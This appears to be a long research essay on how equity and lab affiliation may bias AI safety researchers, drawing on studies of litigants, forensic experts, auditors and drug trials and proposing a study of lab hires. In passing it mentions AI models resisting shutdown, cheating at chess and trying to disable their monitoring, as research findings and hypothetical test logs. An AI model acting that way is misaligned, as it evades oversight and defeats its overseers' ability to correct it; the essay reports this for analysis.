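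Unlike Scholl's proposal, this safeguard depends on Carlsmith's own judgement, and the equity may make him less likely to conclude that he should divest. Sale restrictions could also delay him for months after he decides, although he could pledge the shares to charity sooner. He could strengthen the safeguard by setting a date by which he will either divest or publish his reasons for keeping the equity, and by asking someone with no stake in Anthropic to hold him to it.

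## The case that every camp is biased and that arguments should be judged on their merits

Carlsmith could ask someone with no stake in Anthropic to hold him to a deadline, but he might struggle to find anyone who follows AI safety closely and has no stake in what people believe about it. Critics of the labs often earn their living from the subject too. Some people therefore want everyone to stop discussing motives and argue about the evidence instead. They usually argue that people in every camp have interests that could bias them, and that pointing to a person's motive does not refute what the person says. The second claim would be true even if only one camp had anything to gain.

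### Interests on every side

In an online discussion, someone accused the founders of Mechanize, a company that works on speeding up AI, of letting money shape their views. A critic then said that the accusation could apply just as easily to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. According to the critic, MIRI pays its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and its president, Nate Soares, $235,000. If they announced that the danger was small, the critic argued, donations would probably dry up and both men would lose their jobs. The critic did not claim that money had shaped the two men's views.

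Others replied that the two sides have different amounts of money at stake. The relevant amount is how much people would lose by changing their minds, which may have little to do with how much they earn. Soares used to be a software engineer at Microsoft and Google, and one participant put the starting salary of a safety researcher at OpenAI at $310,000–460,000 plus equity, so Soares might well earn more if he stopped worrying about AI risk. A founder of Mechanize could become a billionaire if the company succeeds. Both sides having interests doesn't mean that their biases are equally large or that they cancel out.

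Yudkowsky answered that he had once received a gift of cryptocurrency, partly meant to make him feel freer to change his mind. He had also changed MIRI's mission twice and kept his job. In 2001 he told its main backer, who was paying for rapid progress towards advanced AI, that making such AI safe might be a problem. In the early 2020s he decided that the technical work would not be finished in time, and MIRI turned mostly to warning the public. This is good evidence that he can change course, but both changes were towards greater worry, so nobody has seen what his donors would do if he became less worried.

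Independent researchers also depend on donors and peers. *Motivation gaps*, an essay by a sceptic of AI risk, estimates funding for AI safety at about half a billion dollars and counts almost no organisations dedicated to arguing that the risk is small. A writer who wants a steady income from writing about AI risk therefore has a reason to agree with the funders. A writer who came to think the risk was small would probably need a new funder and new colleagues.

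Nearly everyone in the field also has an interest in believing that AI is about to transform the world, because they would matter more if it were. Lab staff, outside evaluators and campaigners all share this bias, so comparing the camps with one another cannot reveal it.

Researchers may also favour the kind of work they enjoy. In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, a character called Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When a friend says she mainly cares about human welfare, he tells her the opera is best for that too. A researcher is in a similar position if they love studying the inner workings of models and conclude that this is also the best way to prevent a catastrophe.

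Suppose a researcher could do ten kinds of safety research, and how much she enjoys each is unrelated to how useful it is. Her favourite would have a one in ten chance of being the most useful. Her real odds are better, since people tend to do better work when they enjoy it, but she still has a reason to check whether her favourite is the most useful. A critic who enjoys public argument and has decided that it is what the world most needs has the same reason to check.

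### Who joins the field and who speaks

A field can have skewed opinions even if nobody in it reasons badly. Linch, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, made this argument in 2021 about effective altruism, the movement that much of AI safety grew out of. A friend who worked in cryptocurrency trading had pointed out that most new crypto companies made sense only if bitcoin would rise at least fivefold. Even if everyone's estimate of bitcoin's value were unbiased, the people who started or joined those companies would be the ones whose estimates happened to be high.

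The same selection process could produce both lab optimists and lab critics. Suppose 1,000 people each estimate the chance that a lab's safety plan will fail. The right answer is 30%, and their honest errors form a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Those with estimates below 20% are willing to join the lab, and those above 40% become full-time critics. Each group has about 160 people. The lab's staff put the risk at 15% on average and the critics put it at 45%, although nobody engaged in wishful thinking. The other 680 or so people, whose average estimate is right, take other jobs.

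Linch added that people also choose whether to voice their opinions. The 680 in the middle have little reason to write about the lab, so a newcomer hears mostly from the two extremes. *Motivation gaps* makes a similar point about AI risk in general. People who expect a catastrophe feel obliged to organise, write and answer objections. Most of those who don't expect a catastrophe read an article or two and move on, and the few who bother to argue are often angry or amused. The newcomer finds careful arguments on one side and insults on the other, which is weak evidence of who is right. The more motivated side is sometimes correct, as it was about the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

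Lab employees also choose whether to speak under their own names. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the public list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of leading AI companies. By 28 July 2026 the list had 1,134 signatories, of whom 267 had withheld their names and 533 were from Anthropic. Those who withheld their names may have had various reasons, but anyone who judged opinion inside the labs by named statements alone would have missed nearly a quarter of the signatories.

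Linch proposed that outside reviewers could tell motivated reasoning from ordinary error by checking whether most of an organisation's mistakes favour the conclusion its staff wanted. Honest mistakes should hurt the organisation's case about as often as they help it.

This test can indicate bias where there is none. Suppose a lab estimates the value of 20 safety methods without bias and adopts the two that look best. Errors in their favor probably helped those two rank highest, so a later review will tend to find that the lab overrated them. Reviewers could allow for this by checking the estimates for all 20 methods, including the 18 the lab rejected.

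A researcher at Anthropic cannot correct for selection by asking her colleagues or reading the company's best-known critics. She would learn more from people who did not choose their role because of their view of the lab. They might include computer scientists in other fields, or people who turned down an offer from Anthropic for family reasons.

### When a motive is a reason for doubt

The "genetic fallacy" is the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from instead of the evidence for it. Suppose the researcher publishes the logs of 1,000 test runs in which a model never tried to disable its monitoring. Her $10 million of shares cannot change what is in the logs, so a critic who distrusts the result has to find a flaw in it, for example that the model could tell it was being tested.

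Some attacks on a source have no bearing on its work. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, partly because METR's chief executive has advocated open borders. Readers can ignore this when judging METR's measurements.

Money is more relevant. Kevin Bass (2026), who made the claims about Good Ventures' Anthropic shares, adds that the same funders support the Tarbell Center, which places articles about AI risk in major publications. He argues that as Anthropic grows, its allies can afford to issue louder warnings regardless of the facts. If he is right about the funding, readers should not treat ten warnings from groups with the same donors as ten independent opinions. They would still need another reason to reject any one warning.

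A researcher's motives matter most when readers must trust a judgement they cannot check. If she says only that she has seen a lab's internal results and is not worried, her word is all the evidence readers have, and that evidence is weaker if she would lose money by saying otherwise.

Even a published argument can require a lot of trust from readers. A consultant who worked for a medical device company in the 1990s reread his cost-effectiveness analysis of its device about a decade later and saw that he had shaded almost every choice slightly in the company's favour. He had thought he was being objective, and the peer reviewers had found nothing wrong because each estimate was reasonable by itself. Small errors in the same direction can compound into a large one. If a result comes from multiplying ten numbers and each is 5% too favourable, the result is 63% too favourable. Readers who know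 who paid for such an analysis have a reason to check every estimate in it.

Researchers can publish more of their work so that readers have to take less on trust. Critics of one group, known for experiments in which AI models cheat at chess or resist being shut down, complained that anyone could guess its findings from its views. A member replied that scientists who suspected that cigarettes cause cancer also had a motive, and could still do good research if they reported negative results and did not overstate their claims. The group publishes its transcripts and code so that others can rerun the experiments. This answers most doubts about those experiments, but readers still cannot see which others the group decided not to run.

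A lab researcher who has shown critics her evidence can therefore fairly ask them to judge her arguments on their merits. That standard isn't enough when she examines her own beliefs. Her view that Anthropic does more good than harm rests on hundreds of impressions that she can't lay out and recheck. She has to take her own judgement on trust, much as an outsider would, and her motives are a reason to trust it less.

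Telling a researcher that everyone is biased doesn't help her much, because she still doesn't know which of her beliefs to re-examine. A year after writing about bias in effective altruism, Linch knew of no important decision that the argument had changed, and planned to make more specific criticisms in future.

### Whether labs exaggerate the danger for profit

The most common accusation about motives is that AI companies talk about extinction because it is profitable. In one version, the talk helps sales because a product that could kill everyone sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. In another, it frightens governments into passing rules that only a few big companies can meet. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) considers all such stories clearly false.

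His first argument is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control, and 72% wanted safety research to be given higher priority. The survey is more informative than a list of famous names because the organisers chose people for their papers rather than their views on risk. However, worried researchers may have been more likely to answer.

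Alexander also cites Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Bengio and Hinton have both warned of catastrophe, while LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried. Alexander counts Hinton as unaffiliated, but Hinton left Google in 2023 to give these warnings, so he fits better with former insiders such as Kokotajlo and Coxon. Alexander's evidence shows that worry is common among people who don't profit from it. He gives no separate figures for company staff, so his evidence doesn't show that worry is equally common inside and outside the labs.

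His second argument is that lab leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, discussed the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he did not work in the tech industry. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. Altman's statement is weaker evidence because he co-founded OpenAI that same year.

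Alexander adds that these would be incredibly dumb corporate plots. The reaction to Evan Hubinger's public warning in September supports Alexander's point. Newport treated the warning as a threat, not an advertisement, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

Alexander's evidence is a good answer to the charge that the companies invented the danger. It doesn't address the charge that employees trust their own lab too much. The survey was about AI in general, not Anthropic, and someone can sincerely fear AI and still be wrong about which company should build it.

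Amodei's early warnings leave the same question open. In 2017 he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could cooperate. He now runs one of the leading competitors. He may have learned that other developers would not cooperate, or he may have come to accept a race he had a good chance of winning.

Hubinger's views also show why the two charges need separate answers. He doubts that Anthropic is on track to solve alignment, but he believes it is trying its best. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reports that he also believes today's models pose little risk. His interests give him no obvious reason to say the company is off track, but they do give him a reason to think well of its efforts and current products. Although he may be right about both, outsiders should check these favorable views more carefully than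 his doubts about alignment.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind wrote in another discussion that he would be shocked if even half of the safety staff he knew at the labs were not strongly motivated by reducing the risk of catastrophe. A critic replied that this was compatible with the critic's view that the industry keeps people whose concerns do not interfere with the business and loses the rest. If the critic is right, meeting sincere colleagues every day should not reassure a lab researcher very much.

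### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics accused the company of trusting itself too much. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to the signatories, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet races to build it first, and uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, reports that about 430 people had signed by the following evening.

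Constantin (2026) reports in *Not a safe AI company* that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, alleged motivated reasoning rather than lying when he said the signatories rarely agree with one another but are all worried by "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

The signatories have interests too. Soares signed, as did the leaders of several groups that campaign and raise money for a pause in AI development. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a rival of Anthropic, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes openly released models. But these interests conflict. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, has little to gain from a pause. A single bias is unlikely to explain agreement among people with opposed interests, so their agreement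 is stronger evidence than the same number of signatures from one camp.

The signatories' agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the organisers sought people who agreed, and we can't tell from the number of signatures how many others declined. The signatories may also have different complaints in mind. They accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which Verdon could take to mean too much regulation, while the Center for AI Safety itself accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

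Hendrycks has also claimed that some groups agreed in private but feared for their relationships or funding. This is what one would expect if Linch's argument is right, and if the claim is true, the list of names understates support among the people who know Anthropic best. But outsiders cannot check the claim unless some of those groups come forward. For now it depends on Hendrycks's word, so it is relevant that he has an interest in making the coalition look larger than it is.

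His motive matters much less when judging the specific charges, which Constantin lists. The Center for AI Safety says that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning about it. It also says that in February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. Anyone can check the first charge in the share prospectus and the second by comparing two versions of the policy. Whether these actions make Anthropic unsafe is a matter of judgement. An employee who thinks they don't could ask whether she would have said the same if OpenAI had taken them.

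## How far money and affiliation shift expert judgement

An employee can ask herself whether she would have judged the same actions more harshly at OpenAI, but she can't repeat the judgement without her shares and colleagues. Experimenters can approximate that test by giving many people the same evidence, randomly assigning each person to a side, and comparing the groups' answers. Random assignment makes the groups roughly alike at the start, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the assigned side caused the difference.

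The size of that difference matters to the dispute between Scholl and Carlsmith. If an interest barely moves expert judgement, a researcher who refuses equity gives up a lot of money for little benefit. The more it moves judgement, the better Carlsmith's precautions need to be.

### Plaintiffs, defendants and their lawyers

In the 1990s the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues built an experiment around a real Texas lawsuit, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000 after a crash. One participant played the motorcyclist and another the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew that a judge had already ruled on the same material. Before negotiating, each privately guessed the judge's award and said what settlement would be fair. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without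 a deal.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, report results for 26 pairs of MBA students who took the roles of plaintiff and defendant and had no help in avoiding bias. The plaintiffs' guesses of the judge's award were on average $21,783 higher than the defendants', a gap of about 70% of the actual award of $30,560. The students earned money or course points for an accurate guess, so they had no reason to exaggerate. The disagreement also cost them, since 35% of the pairs failed to settle and ran up fees until time ran out.

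*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an earlier version of the experiment that varied when participants learned which side they were on. Some learned their role before reading the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guesses. Everyone wanted to win by the time the bargaining started, but only the first group already wanted to win when they read the file. The experimenters expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to revise an unbiased estimate they had already made. As they predicted, the pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often.

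*Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated this version in a computer laboratory. People again settled less often when they knew their roles first, but the drop was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data slightly favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, partly because the drop could be traced entirely to people giving more weight to the legal arguments for their own side. The direction of the effect looks fairly secure, but the original experiment probably overstated its size.

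If it matters whether a researcher reads the evidence before or after joining a lab, her opinion of Anthropic from before she thought of working there deserves some extra weight. She has read everything since then as an employee.

Arguing for a side can shift people's judgement even when they gain nothing if it wins. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used a classroom exercise with 391 students at two leading US law schools. In groups of three, one student argued the government's side of an insider-trading case, one argued the defendant's side and one played the judge. Most spent under an hour on the case, including a ten-minute argument. They then predicted anonymously who would win in the Supreme Court. Over 50% of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than 20% of those who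 had argued for the defendant. The student judges fell in between. In two of the six semesters, Spamann reminded half the students to answer as neutral observers, but the reminder had no detectable effect.

The true chance of a government win was the same for everyone, so at least one group must have been wrong, although the experiment cannot show which. The experiment also gives reason to doubt that wanting to win is the whole cause. Spamann points to earlier research in which the bias persisted after the role ended, when people no longer had any motive to favour their old side. Someone who has spent an hour building a case may simply come to see the evidence as supporting it.

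Scholl's proposal would not reduce this kind of bias. An evaluator paid in cash still spends her days among people who are building a case that the next model is ready, and so does a critic whose job is to argue that it isn't.

### Forensic experts

Students may be easier to sway than professionals. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested 108 practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, whose scores help courts decide whether a sex offender is too dangerous to release. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the experts received two days of free training in two standard scoring tools and agreed to return a few weeks later to score real offenders' files. They believed this was a genuine consulting job. Some thought they were working for the prosecution and others for the public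 defender, but all scored the same four offenders.

Each expert first met a lawyer, played by an actor, who made mildly slanted remarks. The defence lawyer might say that the data show not every sex offender is at high risk of reoffending. The experts received $400 each, and the lawyers hinted at more paid work later.

Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give offenders higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the same offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. The gap was wider on the tool that left more to the expert's judgement.

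Like these experts, a lab evaluator applies a standard test for a client who would prefer one answer, and she hopes to keep working for that client. But the experiment combined pay, a friendly meeting and the prospect of more work, so its results don't show which of them shifted the scores. Murrie and colleagues conclude only that some of the experts showed allegiance to their side, and an average gap can come from a few people who shift a lot.

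Later experiments have not always reproduced the effect. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) gave a summary of a child abuse case to 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess the credibility of witness statements. They randomly assigned the participants to work for the defence, the lawyer representing the child's side or the court. Overall credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the statement than those working for the child's side did. Otzipka and Volbert had hoped for 206 participants, so they could have missed a modest effect on the ratings. They also describe an earlier experiment by another team in which letters from the opposing parties did not produce any allegiance.

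This pattern would be hard to spot in a lab's safety report. Two evaluators could both rate a model "moderate risk", while one filled her summary with the tests it passed and the other with the runs in which it tried to disable its monitoring. Executives who read only the summary would get a different impression from each.

### Auditors

Auditors may be the closest parallel, because a company pays them to check its accounts. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms five cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. They told half to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The company group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for the investor group. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, but that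 difference could have been due to chance.

Eight percentage points is a modest effect, but the auditors had little reason to be biased, since the client was imaginary and nobody's pay depended on the answer. They were also alert to bias. They had all come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and they had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". A real client can take its business elsewhere, so the effect in practice could well be larger.

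Biased public reports could come from people who privately know better. Moore and colleagues tested this in two further experiments, with members of the public instead of auditors. Participants acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a company and gave a public opinion of its value. Each then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenter would see. They were asked to be as impartial as they could in the private valuation, and in one experiment they earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million at which a panel of professors had valued the company. The private valuations were biased too, so the agents apparently believed their own figures. This fits the theory of "moral seduction" that Moore, Tetlock and colleagues had put forward in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), which is that professionals often do not notice how far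 a conflict of interest has compromised them.

The bias persisted in private in these two experiments, which suggests that an anonymous poll of a lab's staff would remove the fear of speaking out but leave sincere bias in place. It is less certain that professional auditors would also have kept their bias in private, since they did not take part in either experiment.

### Drug trials

The largest body of evidence from outside laboratory experiments comes from medicine, where researchers have spent decades comparing trials paid for by the maker of a drug or device with trials that had other funding. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers making such comparisons, which covered more than 8,000 trials according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely to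 find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of every 100 independent trials found that a product worked, one would expect about 76 of every 100 sponsored trials to find the same.

Poor methods do not seem to explain the gap. Cochrane found no difference between the two groups on the usual measures of quality, such as how the trial assigned patients to treatments and whether it reported all its planned outcomes. Sponsored trials did better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment). Adjusting for these measures would probably leave most or all of the gap. But a trial can score well on all of them and still favour its sponsor, for example by comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one.

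The degree of company involvement may matter as well. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with at least some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. The figure was 93% when only industry employees had analysed the data and 87% for the other trials, a difference that could be due to chance. Trials with exciting results get cited more, so these percentages are probably higher than for trials in general.

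### Influence and selection

Sponsored trials could have better results even if every scientist involved were fair, because a company choosing between two drugs will normally pay for a large trial of the one it expects to work. The gap in results between sponsored and other trials therefore reflects both the influence of money on researchers and companies' choices about what to test.

Cochrane also found that the written conclusions of sponsored trials agreed with the trials' own results less often than in other trials. This is harder to explain by sponsors picking promising drugs, because that can improve the results but gives nobody a reason to describe them inaccurately. Only six papers measured this agreement, so the estimate is rough.

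Forensic psychology has the same problem, and researchers have studied it both in real trials and by experiment. An article from Palo Alto University describes trials in which opposing experts scored the same offenders on a checklist for psychopathy. The prosecution's experts gave an average of about 24 and the defence's experts about 18. Lawyers may simply have hired experts who already leaned their way, as Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*. Only an experiment could show whether being hired also changes an expert's opinion, so Murrie and his colleagues ran one. Their experts did not choose a side and no lawyer chose them, so selection could not have produced the difference in their scores.

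Experts' existing views also affect which work they accept. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. 140 would accept death-penalty cases from either side or from the court. Another 18 would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty most strongly. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. The 42 who refused all such cases also opposed the death penalty more than the 140 did, so the experts who take part are on average less opposed to it than the profession as a whole. Opinion inside AI labs is probably skewed in a similar way, because some safety researchers refuse to work at any lab.

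A lab's hiring choices can also hide how much the job changes researchers' beliefs. Suppose academics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% on average, and a lab that wants people who take the danger seriously hires safety researchers who put it at 40%. If working there lowers their estimate to 25%, a survey would show no difference between lab staff and academics, even though the job has shifted the staff's estimate by 15 percentage points.

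### Studies of AI researchers

Studies of company money in AI research have mostly measured how common it is. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched the text of 10,772 papers from three major conferences between 2015 and 2019. Among papers whose authors listed only academic affiliations, 15–20% mentioned a company in their acknowledgements. Only three of the 10,772 papers contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. A search for company names cannot distinguish a large grant from thanks to a friend at Google, and the study did not test whether papers with company ties reached conclusions more favourable to companies.

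The effect of money and affiliation on expert judgement would be harder to test in AI safety than in medicine. Most drug trials test whether a product works, so a reviewer can count how many found that it does. AI safety papers address many different questions, and often it isn't clear which answer a lab would prefer.

Companies may have more influence over which questions their researchers study. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving the use of human feedback in training, which also makes chatbots more pleasant to use and therefore easier to sell. One paper created a misaligned model to study it. None dealt with keeping a model under control if it turns out to be misaligned, or with the dangers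 of many AI systems interacting.

Commercial incentives could explain this pattern, but there are also innocent explanations. Staff may have thought human feedback was the most promising approach, or the labs may have done other work without publishing it. Anthropic has since published several studies of deliberately misaligned models, so a lack of commercial appeal did not stop it from studying the subject for long. A skewed choice of topics also does not show that the papers' conclusions are skewed.

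Opinion surveys address more directly whether working at a lab changes what people believe. But Alexander, who relies on the 2024 survey of mostly academic researchers, gives no separate figures for company staff.

Neither his evidence nor the two studies of published papers isolates the effect of employment. A one-off survey comparing lab staff with academics on risk, timelines or trust in the labs could not isolate it either, because people who join labs may already have held different views and because lab staff know things that academics don't.

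### From courtrooms to AI labs

For now, anyone estimating how a lab job affects a researcher's judgement has to extrapolate from other professions. The most obvious difference is the amount of money. The forensic experts earned $400. If Anthropic's share price falls by 5%, the researcher with $10 million of stock loses $500,000, which is 1,250 times as much. The bias cannot grow in proportion, because an opinion can only move so far, and Spamann's students shifted a long way for no money. Large sums may add a lot to the bias, or joining a side may produce most of it.

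It is just as hard to adjust for how long someone has worked at a lab. In one semester, Spamann's students learned their roles five days ahead instead of half an hour, and the gap between the two sides was, if anything, smaller. The semesters differed in other ways too, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that bias builds up steadily over the years. A new employee's view of the lab may shift in her first week, so being new doesn't guarantee that she is unbiased.

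Labs also choose many of their safety staff for their concern about AI. The people in the experiments usually had no prior opinion about the case, so someone who has worried about AI for ten years should be harder to sway. But this applies much more to her belief that AI is dangerous than to her belief that Anthropic is handling the danger well, which she probably formed more recently.

Her role might even push her the other way, because a safety evaluator's job is to look for faults rather than to argue for a client, as a lawyer does. If people drift towards believing the case they are building, an evaluator whose team takes pride in breaking models could become too pessimistic about them. This is more likely if her manager rewards her for finding problems than if her manager has promised a release date.

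Feedback is scarce in all of these professions. Babcock and colleagues doubted that experience would correct litigants' bias, because they would have to lose in court many times before they questioned their own judgement rather than the judge's. Lab researchers get even less feedback, because when a released model causes no disaster, it may have been safe or the lab may have been lucky.

The forensic experts showed more bias when using the more subjective tool, which also fits Herd's view that bias has more influence where there is less direct evidence. The experiments make it likely that a lab job makes people view that lab more favourably, by enough to change some close decisions. They do not support a specific estimate of the effect, which could be close to zero for a careful individual.

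### A study of people before and after they join

Asking the same researchers before and after they join a lab would give a better estimate. The organisers would recruit people when they apply for safety jobs, before they know whether they will get an offer. Each applicant would give probabilities on a set of questions about the lab, its rivals and AI in general, and answer them again six months, one year and two years later. Comparing each person's later answers with their first ones would remove the effect of differences in opinion that existed before they applied.

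Everyone's opinions also change with the news, so the study would need a comparison group. The best one would be people who accepted an offer but could not take it up because of a visa problem or a family illness. Applicants who narrowly missed an offer would be the next best, but they might come to resent the lab, which would make the effect of joining look larger than it is. Suppose those who joined lowered their estimate of the chance that the lab's safety plan will fail from 30% to 20%, while the comparison group went from 30% to 27%. The effect of joining would be about 7 percentage points.

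Part of those 7 points could reflect knowledge rather than bias. To help tell them apart, the survey should include some questions that will be settled within a year or two, such as whether outside testers will find a serious flaw that the lab missed, or whether the lab will weaken one of its written safety commitments. If the new employees have learned something, their forecasts should become more accurate than the comparison group's. If they are biased, their errors should tend to favour their own lab but not its rivals.

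The study would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, if individual changes vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. That is a lot of safety researchers, but several labs could take part. The organisers would have to keep the answers secret from employers, because new staff might otherwise give the answers they think their managers want.

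A lab willing to go further could randomly assign new staff to receive either equity or the same value in cash. If opinions of the lab rose much more among staff with equity, Scholl's proposal would remove much of the problem. If they rose equally in both groups, the Anthropic employee who blamed their surroundings more than their shares would probably be right.

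## Whether people can find and correct their own bias by reflection

Until a lab runs an experiment like that, a researcher can only try to work out by reflection how far her job has moved her views. The Anthropic employee who could hardly remember thinking about their equity had tried this and found nothing. That is evidence against bias only to the extent that people can detect their own.

### The bias blind spot

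People see bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, first measured it by giving 24 Stanford students descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, and asking them to rate how strongly they and the average American showed each one. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves 5.3 on average and the average American 6.75. When another class compared themselves with their own classmates, the gap was smaller, at 0.8 points.

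The students did not claim to be better than their classmates at avoiding procrastination or fear of public speaking. People notice those failings when they happen or soon afterwards. Motivated reasoning usually goes unnoticed, so it is likely to be among the failings people are worst at seeing in themselves.

Telling people about a bias they have just shown doesn't help them much to see it in themselves. Pronin and her colleagues asked 91 Stanford students to rate themselves on traits such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better overall than the average Stanford student. After reading that 70–80% of people do this, only 19 of the 79 said that an objective measure would rate them lower than they had rated themselves. The other 60 said their ratings were accurate or too modest. Some of them were surely right, but if the 91 were typical Stanford students, only about half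 should have been above average.

These were small studies, but the main result has held up. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) found the same gap in preregistered experiments with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. It also cites research in which doctors thought that gifts from drug companies swayed their colleagues but not themselves. In Murrie's experiment, forensic experts' scores shifted towards the side that hired them. Yet in surveys cited by *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022), forensic experts saw bias as much more of a problem for other experts than for themselves.

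The usual way of measuring the blind spot may exaggerate it. Mandel and his colleagues found the blind spot again in two experiments with 1,057 people, but they suspect that the wording of the question produces much of the gap between people's ratings of others and of themselves. Participants first read that people in general show a certain bias, which gives them a reason to rate the average person as biased but implies nothing about them in particular. In one experiment, 74% of participants rated the average person above the middle of the scale, and 50% rated themselves above it. If this explanation is right, people are less deluded about themselves than the original studies suggested, but that is no reason to trust a self-rating.

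Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, attributes the blind spot partly to people judging their own bias by looking inward, although bias mostly works outside awareness. The researcher judges a colleague's bias by what he does and how people in his position usually behave, but when she wonders about her own, she searches for a feeling of being influenced and doesn't find one. She would do better to judge herself by the same kinds of evidence, such as which logs she read, how long she spent on each, and whether her past mistakes tended to be in one direction.

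### Whether intelligence or expertise helps

AI safety researchers are clever and many know the literature on bias well, but cleverness doesn't seem to help people see their own biases. In 2012 the psychologists Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that people who scored higher on measures of thinking ability had slightly larger blind spots. They were generally no less prone to the biases themselves, so their greater confidence in their own objectivity was unjustified.

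A New Yorker article about this research, titled "Why smart people are stupid", gave readers the impression that clever people are more biased. A commenter in *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* pointed out that the paper claimed only that sophistication does not reduce the blind spot. Mandel and his colleagues tested people's ability directly instead of relying on self-reported exam scores, and found a small correlation of 0.20 between ability and the blind spot, so ability accounts for about 4% of the variation in the blind spot.

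The best-known evidence that skill makes bias worse comes from an experiment on motivated numeracy by Dan Kahan and colleagues. They showed 1,111 Americans a small table of numbers that was easy to misread. For some people the table was about whether a skin cream cured a rash, and for others, whether a ban on carrying handguns reduced crime. People with weak maths skills were about 25 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when the right answer suited their politics, and people with strong maths skills were about 45 points more likely. The more skilled people seemed to use their skill mainly when they disliked the answer the table first appeared to give.

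If numerical ability made people more prone to politically motivated reasoning, which seems plausible, that would be alarming for a field full of mathematicians. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between the two in a large, representative US sample. Herd's review of the evidence, *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, also concludes that the effect has not replicated.

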